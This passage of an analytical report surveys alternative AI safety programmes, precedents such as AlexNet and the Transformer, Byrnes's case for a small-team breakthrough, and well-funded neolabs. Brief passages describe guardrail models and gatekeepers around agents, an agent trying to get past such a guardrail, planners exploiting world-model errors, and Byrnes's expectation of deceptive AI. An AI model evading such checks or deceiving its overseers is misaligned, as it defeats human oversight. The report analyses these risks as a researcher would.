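The sceptic has the stronger case in the narrower dispute, because nobody has shown how to get from two-armed slot machines to a system that writes software, and Demski's suggestion is only a direction for research. Kosoy's position doesn't depend on winning that dispute. She is betting that the theory will be finished in time for someone to use it, and that whoever builds the most powerful AI will still be free to choose a design by then.

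### What each could show by the end of 2028

All three programmes ask people to set limits before an AI acts, so that safety depends less on the aims it picked up in training. ARIA's limits are a specification, Conjecture's are a sequence of reasoning steps, and Kosoy's are a set of possible worlds. Each programme therefore depends on people setting limits that are tight enough to prevent harm but loose enough to keep the AI as useful as a competitor's. The slot-machine experiment showed this trade-off on a small scale.

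ARIA's programme could produce the clearest evidence within two years, because its projects should yield things that attackers can test, such as a firewall written largely by AI with a proof attached. Testers could see whether the firewall withstands a determined attack, and the cost of the proof per line of code would show whether AI has made the method affordable. Success would be good evidence for verified software but much weaker evidence for guaranteed safe AI as Dalrymple and colleagues first described it, since a firewall's specification is far easier to write than a definition of harm. A more relevant test of guaranteed safe AI would put a gatekeeper around a frontier agent doing open-ended work, and measure both the harm the gatekeeper prevented and the useful actions it blocked.

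Cognitive Emulation could be tested quickly and without a frontier lab's compute. Researchers could give the same office task to a modular system and a frontier agent, then compare their accuracy and cost. They could also plant errors in both and count how many a reader catches in each. If Conjecture's customers already use such systems, the company may have some of this data, and its silence since 2024 is mild evidence that the results were not striking.

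Infra-Bayesian researchers could extend their agent to problems where one choice affects the next, and test whether the guarantees still hold with larger sets of hypotheses. That would show whether the mathematics can be computed at a useful scale. It would provide little evidence about alignment, and Kosoy has not promised otherwise. She told Demski's readers in 2025 that two years of work by any method would probably not noticeably reduce the danger, and that she thought the world more likely than not had over 15 years.

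## Have small groups overturned dominant methods in AI before?

None of the programmes described so far has produced a system that competes with a frontier model. Their supporters can answer that deep learning was also an outsider's method not long ago, and that it became dominant soon after three people at a university won a contest. This is the best precedent small groups have, but how much it should encourage them depends on why those three won and how many similar groups failed.

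### AlexNet

In the 2000s, most researchers who taught computers to recognise objects in photographs wrote rules by hand for picking out edges and textures, then trained a fairly simple classifier on the results. Neural networks that learned every stage from the image itself already existed, but few people in the field took them seriously.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began working on the idea for ImageNet, a very large collection of hand-labelled photographs, in 2006. From 2010, programs competed in a yearly contest to sort its pictures into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters that they had trained in under a week on two graphics cards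 made for video games. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent. Within a few years nearly every serious entrant used deep networks.

The ideas behind AlexNet were old. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. This algorithm works out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. Yann LeCun used it to train a deep network for images in 1989, and his group at AT&T Bell Laboratories later built networks that read handwritten cheques in cash machines. Most of the field preferred symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge and rules for a program to apply.

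Hooker mainly blames hardware for the delay. An ordinary processor exchanges data with its memory through a single channel, which is far too slow for the matrix multiplications in a deep network. Graphics chips do many simple calculations at once, and researchers had started running neural networks on them by 2004. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics cards.

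The Toronto team combined a method that was already decades old with chips and data that had only just become good enough. Their rivals were mostly academic teams too, and two gaming cards were enough to reach the frontier of the field. By contrast, Beam needed thousands of much faster chips, even though it isn't a frontier model.

The contest also mattered because researchers in the field accepted it as a fair test, so when AlexNet won by making fewer mistakes, its opponents had little left to dispute. No contest measures whether a training method will still be safe when systems are much more capable, so a method could be safer and still have no comparable result to prove it. The Toronto team also didn't stay outsiders for long, as Google bought their new company in 2013.

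### The Transformer

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the Transformer. The leading language networks of the time, LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), processed text one token at a time, and each step depended on the result of the one before. A Transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with each other at once, which suits graphics chips much better.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) calculates that training all the models for the Transformer paper, including the variants, took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, all on one machine with eight chips. GPT-4's training took an estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$, half a million times as much. A university department could have afforded to develop the Transformer. Google's chips probably mattered less than the salaries and colleagues it provided, and a translation product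 that made the problem worth working on.

Google also published the Transformer's design, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The architecture displaced LSTMs throughout the industry but not the large companies, which could use it to get more from their compute.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took no more compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips, Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years ago. Several came from universities. Researchers at Edinburgh introduced the usual way of splitting rare words into tokens and a simple way of keeping a network's internal numbers in range. A team led from Stanford worked out how to run the Transformer's comparisons between tokens while moving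 much less data to and from memory.

The inventors of these components didn't displace anybody, but the components changed how nearly every large model works. Adoption therefore has the best historical record of any route for small groups. However, Barnett finds that among the innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical one would take around $10^{24}$ operations by 2028.

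### The groups nobody remembers

Barnett's catalogue contains only ideas that worked. He warns that it omits the compute researchers spent on failed experiments, which could be substantial. Histories of AlexNet and the Transformer also leave out failures. Nobody has counted the groups that challenged a dominant method and failed, so we can't tell from these two successes whether one challenger in 20 succeeds or one in 2,000.

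Hooker describes some projects that failed. In 1985, Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, a computer with a huge number of simple processors, but the company went bankrupt after it lost its government funding. Japan's "fifth generation" project designed computers for logic programming, which never became the dominant approach to AI. In the 1990s, engineers made special chips for neural networks, but each new version cost too much and there were too few customers.

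Hinton's capsule networks are an even better example. He had overturned the field in 2012 with two gaming cards, and by 2017 he was one of its most famous scientists and worked at Google. That year, when the Transformer also appeared, he and two colleagues proposed capsule networks, which were meant to cope better with rotated objects and with the way parts make up a whole. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips, and they never replaced the standard design.

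Survivorship can also mislead in the opposite direction. A list of failed ideas from 1995 would have included neural networks, so a few of today's failures are presumably just early. That helps only people who can wait, since LeCun's 1989 network came 23 years before AlexNet.

### Compute and chips pick winners

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten the alternatives by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says researchers tend to plan as if the amount of computation available were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps for a while, until somebody with more compute overtakes them using a simpler method. In chess, Sutton recalls, the programs that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on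 massive search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had spent their careers on methods that used human understanding of the game.

This lesson is about methods, though people often use it against small groups. AlexNet is an example, since a small team using a general learning method beat rivals that designed features by hand. Among the safety proposals, the lesson counts most against Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation, which depends on writing down how people reason. It also counts against guaranteed safe AI wherever experts have to write the world model. LawZero's Predictor is a general learner that should improve with more compute, so Sutton's argument is no objection to its design, but it does raise doubt about whether LawZero can pay for the compute. Sutton generalised from history, mostly from narrow tasks such as chess, where everyone agreed what winning meant.

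Hooker's explanation gives luck a larger role. A *hardware lottery* is what happens when an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its competitors. She estimated in 2020 that a new generation of chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. A manufacturer needs a use that will outlast the development time, so it designs for the networks that already make money, which makes them cheaper to run relative to everything else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI and warns that chips built around the Transformer could hold back methods such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage roughly and then refines it.

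*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are common and so helping to create a market for them. This seems realistic for a large community over a decade, but not for a small non-profit. Proposals therefore differ in how much they depend on luck with hardware. LawZero would change the data and the training target but could keep a standard network, which existing chips already suit. A proposal that depends on unusual operations would have to compete with the labs on chips that manufacturers designed for the labs.

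### Do better algorithms need scale?

A small group with a good enough idea might not need the labs' compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a widely used estimate that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If such gains were available to everyone, better methods could make up for a very large difference in budget.

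Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern Transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, such as its way of encoding word order or the algorithm that adjusts its weights, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Their individual gains, including the gain from replacing LSTMs, multiply to 21.7, but the actual combined gain was 7.9. Even with generous estimates for things they couldn't test, such as better data, the total stayed under 100.

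They then looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million, and fitted a scaling curve to each kind. Suppose the reducible loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and as $C^{-\beta}$ for the new one. The old method then needs $f(C)$ times as much compute as the new one to do equally well, where

$$f(C) = k\,C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

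and $C$ is the compute the old method uses. If the two slopes are equal, the advantage is a constant $k$ at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger, the advantage keeps growing as the budget does.

The Transformer and the LSTM had different slopes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, and the fitted curves give a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017. But a Transformer without its later refinements had almost the same slope as a modern one, so those refinements help a small developer about as much as a large one.

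| Source of the gain, extrapolated to 2023 compute | Factor | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to Transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance between network size and data | 3.7 | Yes |
| The other improvements together | 2.6 | No |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the two changes whose benefits grow with scale make up 88 per cent of the total. A developer limited to $10^{16}$ operations, which one modern graphics card can perform in a few minutes, might have gained a factor of only 20 over the period, less than the improvement in chips. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers much more than small ones. They add that an important idea can look modest or even harmful at small scale, so a group with little compute might discard it.

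The total depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the table extends its curve to a budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the 352 a good deal, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at scale than tuning Transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changes in slope and found them negligible, although it relied on published results from many different models rather than controlled experiments.

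*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large scales, but suggests this may be because developers were scaling up and so looked for methods that do well at scale. If so, methods that are very efficient at small scale might exist, and few people with money have looked for them.

Even in the comparison that used the least compute, the Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM. A small group could have discovered an advantage that large, but most of its value appeared only with more compute than a small group had.

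### Very small models and hard puzzles

In 2025 two very small models seemed to show, through their results on ARC-AGI, that scale mattered less than the labs believed. ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to reward solving unfamiliar problems more than recall. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version.

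The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 examples. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that HRM scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, better than many commercial language models. HRM's brain-inspired design used two small networks that updated at different speeds.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, then got better results with a simpler model. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It starts with the puzzle, a draft answer and a block of working memory. It updates the working memory several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. She reports scores of 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, both higher than those of DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01 per cent of the parameters.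 The paper won first prize in the competition described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Jolicoeur-Martineau worked at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, so this was another small project inside a very large company.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, checked both models on puzzles the developers had not seen. HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and the Tiny Recursive Model scored about 40 and 6 per cent. These scores are lower than the developers' figures but still remarkable for models of this size.

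The foundation's analysis of HRM cast more doubt on the explanation for its score than on the score itself. Replacing the brain-inspired hierarchy with an ordinary Transformer of similar size lowered the score only slightly. Most of the benefit came from refining the answer repeatedly, and much of the rest came from training on the test puzzles' worked examples. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise reports that later analyses attribute the gains largely to repetition.

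The small models' lead didn't last. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, nine months after the Tiny Recursive Model had reached 8 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol can also write software and answer questions, while the tiny model only solves the kind of puzzle it trained on. The tiny model's score per parameter is still exceptionally high, and nobody has tested the idea with a frontier lab's budget. Even so, the result fits the pattern of the earlier cases, in which a small group found something efficient and large developers passed it by spending more.

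### Byrnes's case for a small team

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a small group to find a kind of AI so much more efficient that the labs' compute will hardly matter. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety and governance instead work as if today's language models will develop smoothly into superintelligence.

People can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from outside the human species. In his view, language models will never be able to do this. He reasons that since people can, the human brain must run some algorithm that makes it possible.

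Byrnes then argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building it must fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with those for the rest of the body. Evolution changed little between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and ourselves. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with no change in brain design. He thinks the brain contains a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that huge amounts of compute and engineering make up for its absence.

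Byrnes guesses, based on his view of what the brain computes, that human-level AI could run on something like one gaming graphics card, and that training it from scratch would take about a thousandth of the compute labs were using in 2022. He says a scaling curve for Transformers can't be used to estimate these requirements, because a different learning algorithm would have a different curve.

Byrnes also expects the final stage to be short. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, like the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned only from its own games. Such a system would look unimpressive for a long time, and most of the difficulty would be in getting it to do anything language models can't. After that, he thinks going from impressive to superintelligent might take 0 to 30 person-years of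 research and at most about two calendar years. Tens of thousands of people and organisations worldwide could afford the training.

Byrnes concedes that a hugely profitable breakthrough rarely goes undiscovered for years after it becomes possible, but he thinks it does happen. That could explain why nobody has found such an algorithm, if one exists, despite the money on offer. Nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, carried a million-dollar prize for years without anyone collecting it, and its proof might still turn out to be short.

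### How well it fits the evidence

Brains learn from far less text than language models and use very little power, so the labs' method can't be the most efficient one possible. Hooker makes the same observation, and it is a good reason not to treat the scaling curves as a law of nature. A small group might also be able to afford the compute, even if Byrnes is too optimistic. By another rough estimate, the brain performs $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations over a human lifetime, and that much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025.

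But a short algorithm can still be hard to find. The size of the genome limits how long the instructions can be, but we can't infer much from it about how many wrong designs researchers would have to try first. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes himself notes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem without success, and that the dozens of theories of the cortex disagree with each other. Some of his critics also doubt the premise. They think the brain is a collection of messy mechanisms, or that the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does and the missing parts lie elsewhere.

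AlexNet shows that a neglected method can become dominant, but it succeeded under the reverse of the conditions Byrnes describes. Deep learning was a backwater until 2012, when researchers had had the algorithm for decades but had lacked the chips. Byrnes thinks they now have the chips and lack the algorithm. Hardware gets cheaper fairly predictably, but nobody can predict when someone will find a new algorithm. Today's chips may also be wrong for a brain-like method, because they suit large matrix multiplications, while brains seem to learn through local changes. Such a method could lose the hardware lottery, as capsule networks did.

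The leap would also be unusually large. Gundlach and colleagues found that all the field's discoveries between 2012 and 2023 together improved learning efficiency by less than a factor of 100 at small scale. Byrnes needs a factor of 1,000 from a single change of method, along with much greater ability. He can fairly reply that they studied only networks that learn to predict text, and that his algorithm would be something else. The same reply applies to the several newer designs that have matched the Transformer without clearly beating it. But he has no past example of a jump this large in learning efficiency.

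HRM, a small, brain-inspired model that didn't imitate human text, is the closest thing to a recent trial. It did surprisingly well, but the brain-inspired part turned out to contribute little. This is only weak evidence against Byrnes, because he never claimed that HRM had the right algorithm. Hardly anything would be strong evidence against him, since he expects the right algorithm to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds. The clearest test is his prediction that language models will stall, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score at least doesn't look like a stall.

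A jump from a toy to superintelligence also seems less likely if partial versions of the algorithm are useful. Investors would notice them, the labs would copy them, and the small group's lead would disappear before it mattered. Some neolabs, with far more money than an academic team, are already looking for a successor to the language model. Byrnes answers that there may be no useful partial versions, because a system that learns from scratch isn't very useful until it is nearly as capable as a person. AlphaZero fits this pattern, but it learned games with exact rules and a clear winner.

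Even if Byrnes is right, his argument gives little hope to a safety group that wants to displace the labs. Tens of thousands of teams could find the algorithm, and most of them aren't working on safety. Byrnes expects a system of this kind to be deceptive and indifferent to human life unless someone makes a breakthrough in alignment first. He therefore regards inventing the new paradigm as part of the problem, and he complains that many of the people trying to do it call their work safety research. If a safety group found the algorithm and published it, anyone with a few chips could build the dangerous version. If the group kept it secret, it would have two years or less to solve alignment before the system surpassed the group, with few outside colleagues to check the work.

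## How far have the newly funded research companies got?

Byrnes expects a small team to find the successor to the language model. Since 2024, investors have funded dozens of teams to look for one, or at least for something the frontier labs don't have. Most of these neolabs were not founded out of concern about safety, but they are the best current evidence on whether outsiders can get a different method funded and built, and whether they stick with it.

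### The money, and what it is up against

The Economist counted 29 neolabs that researchers had founded over two years, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (October 2026). Together they had raised $23 billion. Less than 35 per cent of them (at most ten) had released anything commercial. Just over half had published code, often only a research demonstration.

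Other counts differ because there is no agreed definition of a neolab. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by the investment firm Radical Ventures, counts more than 40 companies and $40 billion over three years. The essay *The Virgin Unicorns* lists only 12 labs, none of which has anything to sell, but still totals more than $29 billion. Project Prometheus, co-founded by Jeff Bezos, accounts for over half of that, and some other counts may leave it out.

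Even the largest funding total is small beside the budgets of the companies that dominate computing. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. LawZero's launch funding and government commitments come to about $250 million at most.

| Who | Money raised or promised (US$) | Time the four companies would need to spend as much |
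|---|---|---|
| LawZero | about 0.25 billion | 3 hours |
| AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company | 1.03 billion | 12 hours |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2 billion | 1 day |
| Safe Superintelligence | 8 billion, as reported | 4 days |
| The Economist's 29 neolabs | 23 billion | 12 days |

The comparison exaggerates the gap in research money, since capital spending buys chips and buildings that also serve cloud customers, but it is a fair guide to who could train a model at frontier scale.

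Investors who back a company without a product are mostly hoping for another OpenAI, which also began as a research lab. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* adds that many leading researchers think language models have hit a dead end, which the big AI companies dispute. Ben Spector, a 25-year-old doctoral student, founded Flapping Airplanes with a new idea for training models but no product in mind. He raised $180 million in January 2026. By October the company had raised another $1 billion to find ways to train AI with less data and compute, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*, and it still had nothing on sale.

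So companies can raise money without results if their founders are famous or their idea could make AI much cheaper. LawZero's idea has a different appeal, and most of its money is to come from governments.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. By January 2026 the company had raised $3 billion, most recently at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever had promised investors very little. He said on a podcast in November 2025 that he had "some ideas that I think are promising" and wanted to investigate them. He also said AI was returning to an "age of research" after five years of scaling.

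By July 2026 Sutskever wanted to scale. Nvidia announced a "substantial investment" in SSI but gave no figure. Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture* cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion, and *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) gives the same amount, citing one source. SSI expects the money and access to Nvidia's newest computing platform to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

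SSI has not disclosed what it would do with the compute. The company says it has spent two years on a new line of research meant to create "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", and public descriptions are no more specific than that. Safety is central to the company's account of itself, because a safe superintelligence is the only product it plans. But outsiders can't tell whether alignment follows from the method or is something SSI hopes to add later, or whether the method is an alternative paradigm at all.

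Nvidia looked at the research before it invested, and Sutskever said the work was "worthy of scaling up". This is some evidence that SSI has found a promising method, but weak evidence about safety. Nvidia sells the chips on which SSI will scale, so it had to decide whether the method would make good use of a large computer, which has little to do with whether the resulting system would do what people intend.

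Unusually, the deal also has SSI working with Nvidia on the design of current and future computing platforms and advising it on where AI is going. Hooker's hardware lottery usually puts newcomers at a disadvantage, but SSI may be able to influence chip design, which no university group or small non-profit can expect to do.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun's Paris-based company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to *AMI Labs*, Sacra's profile for investors. Outsiders can describe its method, unlike SSI's, because LeCun argued for it publicly for years before founding the company.

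The method is the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token, and a video generator predicts the next picture in full. A JEPA system predicts only a summary of what it will observe. In simplified form, training reduces

$$\big\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \big\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is what the system observes now, $a$ is an action, and $y$ is what it observes afterwards. The encoder $E$ turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the predictor $P$ estimates the later list from the earlier one.

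Suppose the observations come from a camera in a moving car. A video generator has to predict how every leaf on every tree will move, which is impossible and irrelevant to driving. A JEPA encoder can omit the leaves and keep the positions of the other cars. But if the encoder gave the same numbers for every scene, predictions would be perfect but useless, so training needs an extra rule that keeps the summaries informative.

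The system chooses an action by testing possible ones in its world model and picking the one whose predicted result has the lowest cost. People write the cost to express a goal, such as reaching an address without touching anything. LeCun bases a safety claim on this design, saying in an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* that such systems can be given goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

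This technical difference answers part of Bengio's complaint about the mainstream. A world model trained this way doesn't learn to imitate the writing of people who want something, and it isn't rewarded for finishing tasks. The agent's goals are in the cost function, where people can read them. But LawZero wants a system with no goals, while LeCun wants an agent whose goals come from its designers. As with provably safe AI, such an agent would be only as good as the goal its designers wrote down. Searching for the plan with the lowest predicted cost also tends to find plans that score well only because the world model is wrong. And if the encoder has dropped something people care about, the cost function can't account for it.

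LeCun's claim therefore rests on the design, and AMI has yet to demonstrate it on a system capable enough to be dangerous. Safety is also not his main reason for leaving language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports from a July conference that he thinks they are a dead end. Controllability is an added benefit of a method he prefers for other reasons. This doesn't weaken the case for the method, because one that people adopt for its ability would carry no alignment tax.

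AMI has no products yet. It has a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla and has explored manufacturing and biomedicine. In September Michael Rabbat, who leads its work on world models, said the company was still researching and building, but gave no product plans or dates, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

### Thinking Machines Lab

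Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Five months later it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, with no product or revenue. According to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati's AI start-up* (2025), the company pitched AI that would be safer, more reliable and useful for more purposes than its rivals'.

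Thinking Machines Lab has delivered more than SSI or AMI, but its work so far is mainstream. It released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company's *Inkling* (2026) describes a transformer with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for any one token, pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that the company used other developers' open models, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, for some of the early data in the reinforcement learning phase.

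In November the company introduced a successor, Inkling 2 Small, trained by rewarding it on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. For many of these, a second AI system graded the model's approach as well as whether the code passed its tests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model solved an average of 54 out of 69 problems in speeding up programs for AI chips, against 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company's own measurements therefore suggest that the model is capable but behind the leading ones. In July the company had said that Inkling was not the strongest model available.

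Thinking Machines differs in giving customers control of its model, Inkling, after training. They can download its weights or adapt it through Tinker, the company's customisation service. The Indian Express article *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* explains that the company means to earn its money from Tinker, not from the model.

Its safety work concerns the release of its models. Before publishing Inkling, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests to see how dangerous a modified copy could be. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of open models people could already download. The procedure is careful, but the standard is weak, because if every developer compares its model with what is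 already out, the most reckless release sets the level for everyone else. The company says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

Thinking Machines is also studying whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge, such as laboratory protocols, out of the pretraining data without making the model worse at everything else. This filtering might be valuable, but any frontier lab could copy it, and it would change the mainstream method's training data without changing the method. Safety was part of Thinking Machines' pitch and is part of its release process, but there is no large technical difference between its approach and the mainstream one.

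### Jev

TypeSafe AI's Jev, released on 15 September 2026, is much more modest than the other systems and the only one that looks like something a safety researcher might have proposed. Its maker, Diogo Almeida, helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. According to ETV Bharat's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Launches Jev, A Chatbot That Makes Decisions Instead Of Text* (2026), a program sends Jev some background, such as a customer's email, along with a question that has a fixed type of answer. Instead of writing text, Jev returns a probability of yes, a choice from a list, or a score on a scale.

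TypeSafe says it trained Jev by rewarding *calibration*, which means that answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be right 80 per cent of the time. One standard way to do this, which may not be TypeSafe's, is to penalise each forecast $p$ by $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. For an event with a true chance of 70 per cent, the expected penalty is

$$0.7\,(1-p)^2 + 0.3\,p^2$$

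which is smallest, at 0.21, when $p$ is 0.7. A bluffer who says 1 expects a penalty of 0.3. A system trained like this has no reason to sound surer than it is, and a business can let it act when it is confident and send the doubtful cases to a person.

Like LawZero's Predictor, Jev takes a question in context and returns a probability. Almeida's motive was different, however. He thought chat models were poor at automating work, and he sells Jev on speed and price. Input costs $0.042 per million tokens and output is free, so a million checks of 2,000 tokens each would cost $84. TypeSafe claims that Jev is 193 times faster and 445 times cheaper (Ferreira, 2026, *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*). These figures, like the claims about calibration, come from the company itself.

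An engineer at Vercel, a web hosting company that uses Jev to judge whether commands are safe to run, published a comparison reporting that Jev was more accurate than the OpenAI model it replaced and 5 to 18 times faster. In this report's terms, Vercel installed an outside company's guardrail within days of its release because it was better and cheaper. This is a small example of the adoption route, and it involved no appeal to safety as a cause.

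Good calibration doesn't show how much protection such a guardrail gives, because calibration is an average and doesn't measure whether a system can tell harmful commands from harmless ones. If one command in a hundred is harmful, a model that answers "1 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated and never raises an alarm. A customer's benchmark of ordinary commands also doesn't test Jev against an agent that is trying to get past it. Nothing in the product stops TypeSafe from later training Jev on the results of its own decisions, which LawZero's design rules out.

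Jev also can't replace the systems it checks, because it can't write commands, explain refusals or fix bugs. If it succeeds, people will use it alongside language models and may use more of both. TypeSafe named it after William Stanley Jevons, the economist who observed that people often use more of a resource when it gets cheaper.

### What outsiders can check

World-model companies avoid discussing their plans while they are still at an early stage so as not to attract rivals, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The head of a firm that supplies them with data said he largely didn't know what the data was for. Such secrecy can make commercial sense, but nobody can look for flaws in an alignment method that its inventors won't describe, and a regulator can't require other companies to use it.

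In *Inkling*, the programmer Willison (2026) reports that the model card for Thinking Machines' first model was much shorter than he expected from an American lab, and that the accompanying documents contained almost nothing of interest about the training data. Still, anyone can download the model and test it.

Odyssey, another world-model company, reported that its model Odyssey-3 scored 66.1 on a test of physical understanding. The score came from one run in which a selection method picked one of eight generated videos for each task, but the test's rules ask for four runs and a measure of their spread. Without the selection, four runs averaged 63.4, as Inc. Russia points out. The difference is small, but readers could see it only because Odyssey released the details. SSI has made no claims precise enough to check like this.

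### Whether the money pulls them back

Commercial funding might draw neolabs back towards the mainstream recipe, because investors eventually want a product and that recipe is the most reliable way to make one. Some of the evidence supports this. Reflection AI, the neolab that makes Beam, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build an open model, and it built one with the mainstream recipe. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs makes three-dimensional scenes instead of chat, but its *Atlas* (2026) describes the company's newest model as a transformer that is "built to scale" and improves with more training compute.

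But neither Reflection AI nor Thinking Machines clearly gave up another method under pressure. Reflection AI set out to build an open model and Thinking Machines a customisable one, and the mainstream method was a sensible choice for both. SSI and AMI raised money for research itself and have so far kept to research. SSI's request for ten times the compute looks like a return to scaling, though a new method may also need scale before it shows good results. Investors seem to influence companies' methods more by choosing which companies to fund than by getting them to change course. A team can more easily raise its next round if its plan leads to a product it can sell or to a very large computer.

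Nvidia has invested in SSI, AMI, Thinking Machines and Flapping Airplanes, so it is betting on several possible successors to the language model at once. But it has less reason to back a method that runs badly on its chips, so its funding might favor methods that suit its hardware.

Investors also judge these companies by different standards than safety researchers do. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital expects the vast majority of neolabs to produce something only incrementally better than the alternatives, which he thinks makes them irrelevant (quoted in Low, 2026). By his measure, a system that was much safer than a frontier model but no more capable would be a failed investment, even though it would be a major success for LawZero.

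Staff departures are easier to see than changes in research methods. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, went to Meta in October 2025, and two more founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026. The largest technology companies were offering some researchers more than $300 million. Thinking Machines recovered and had about 200 staff by July, but a three-person alignment team that lost two members might not recover.

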